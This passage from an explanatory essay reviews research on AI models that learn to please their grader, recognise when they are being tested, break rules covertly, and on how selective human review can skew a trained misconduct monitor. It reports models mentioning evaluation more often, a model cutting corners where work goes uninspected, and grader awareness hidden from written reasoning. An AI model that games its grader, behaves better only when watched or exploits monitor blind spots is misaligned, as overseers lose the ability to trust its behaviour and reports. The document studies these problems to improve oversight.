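Højmark and colleagues used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, to check whether later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

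The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it always identified that party. But on the three other evaluations, a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of a model that had initially leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but small differences on this measure deserve caution, while a difference of 78 points is much harder to dismiss.

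The result doesn't settle whether the model had learned what its overseer *sees*, because the documents changed what the grader rewards, not what it can check. A model could follow the grader's preferences closely without having learned what the grader can't check. One could test for this by writing documents that describe the same preferences but differ on which parts of the work the grader inspects. If the model then cut corners only in the parts described as uninspected, it would have learned to depend on the observation process. The experiment also provides little evidence about how o3 behaved after safety training.

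*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the experiment by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), compares reward-seeking to the X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals instead of disease. It also explains that ordinary safety tests may miss the problem because they have graders too, so a model that follows the grader can score well on them.

### Recognising a test

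A model may also notice that it is being tested, which is different from learning to please a grader. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a collaboration with OpenAI, compared an early and a late checkpoint of a capabilities-focused run without safety training. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues later used the same two checkpoints, so the two findings are not independent evidence.

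The model wrote about being tested much more often, although nobody had trained it to detect tests. Measuring how well it recognised tests also requires the rate at which it mentions them during ordinary tasks, because a model that mentions a test in 20% of evaluations and 20% of ordinary tasks can't tell them apart. Apollo Research notes that the models in its study often guessed the purpose of an evaluation wrongly.

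Training against covert rule-breaking lowered its rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but mentions of evaluation rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That increase by itself doesn't show that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. In separate experiments, however, researchers altered whether o3 reasoned about being evaluated, and such reasoning reduced covert rule-breaking. Part of the improvement after training may therefore come from the model recognising the test, though these figures don't show how much.

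A model's written reasoning can also leave out awareness that affects its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence that the representation affects behaviour than a successful probe would be.

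It remains unclear what a model learns about being unobserved. If the grader scores every training attempt, the data contain no unscored attempts for comparison, so behaviour without a grader depends on how the model generalises. Similarly, if a ward never measures a blood value on certain days, no weighting of the recorded values can recover it for those days.

### Monitors and the transcripts people choose to read

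Companies can also train a monitor, a model that reads transcripts of other AI systems' work and flags possible misconduct. Its labels come from human reviewers, who can't read everything. Suppose there are 10,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 contain an error message, and misconduct occurs in 1% of transcripts with or without one. Reviewers read 90% of the transcripts with an error message and 10% of the others:

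| | With an error message | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Cases of misconduct | 10 | 90 |
| Transcripts read | 900 | 900 |
| Cases found | 9 | 9 |

If the company counts unread transcripts as harmless, the recorded misconduct rate is 0.9% for transcripts with an error message and 0.1% for those without. The monitor learns that misconduct is nine times as likely when there is an error message. The true rate is the same in both groups, so the monitor has learned how reviewers choose which transcripts to read.

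Training only on the transcripts that people read would fix this example, because the rate is 1% in both groups, but this works only if the transcript contains whatever guided the reviewers' choice. Suppose users' complaints, which the monitor never sees, lead reviewers to 45 of the 90 cases without an error message. Among the transcripts without an error message that they read, the rate is then 45/900 = 5%, and the monitor learns that such transcripts are more dangerous. The heart tests of Schubert and colleagues could reverse a ranking in the same way.

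Neither the tampering benchmarks nor the o3 experiments test this part of the analogy. Roger and colleagues chose their trusted examples because they were easy, not because a reviewer had found them suspicious, and Højmark and colleagues examined the model under oversight rather than its monitor. The figures above illustrate a possible effect of selective review on a monitor, not an observed one.

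Researchers could test this directly with fairly modest resources. They could plant misconduct in transcripts, so that they knew every true label, and then hide labels according to two different review rules, keeping the number of transcripts and of known cases the same under each. They would train one monitor on each set and compare the two on the same new transcripts. If the monitors disagreed in the direction of their own review rules, and by more than two monitors trained under the same rule do, they would have learned where the reviewers looked. Adding a few hundred randomly reviewed transcripts to both sets would show how much random review reduces the difference.
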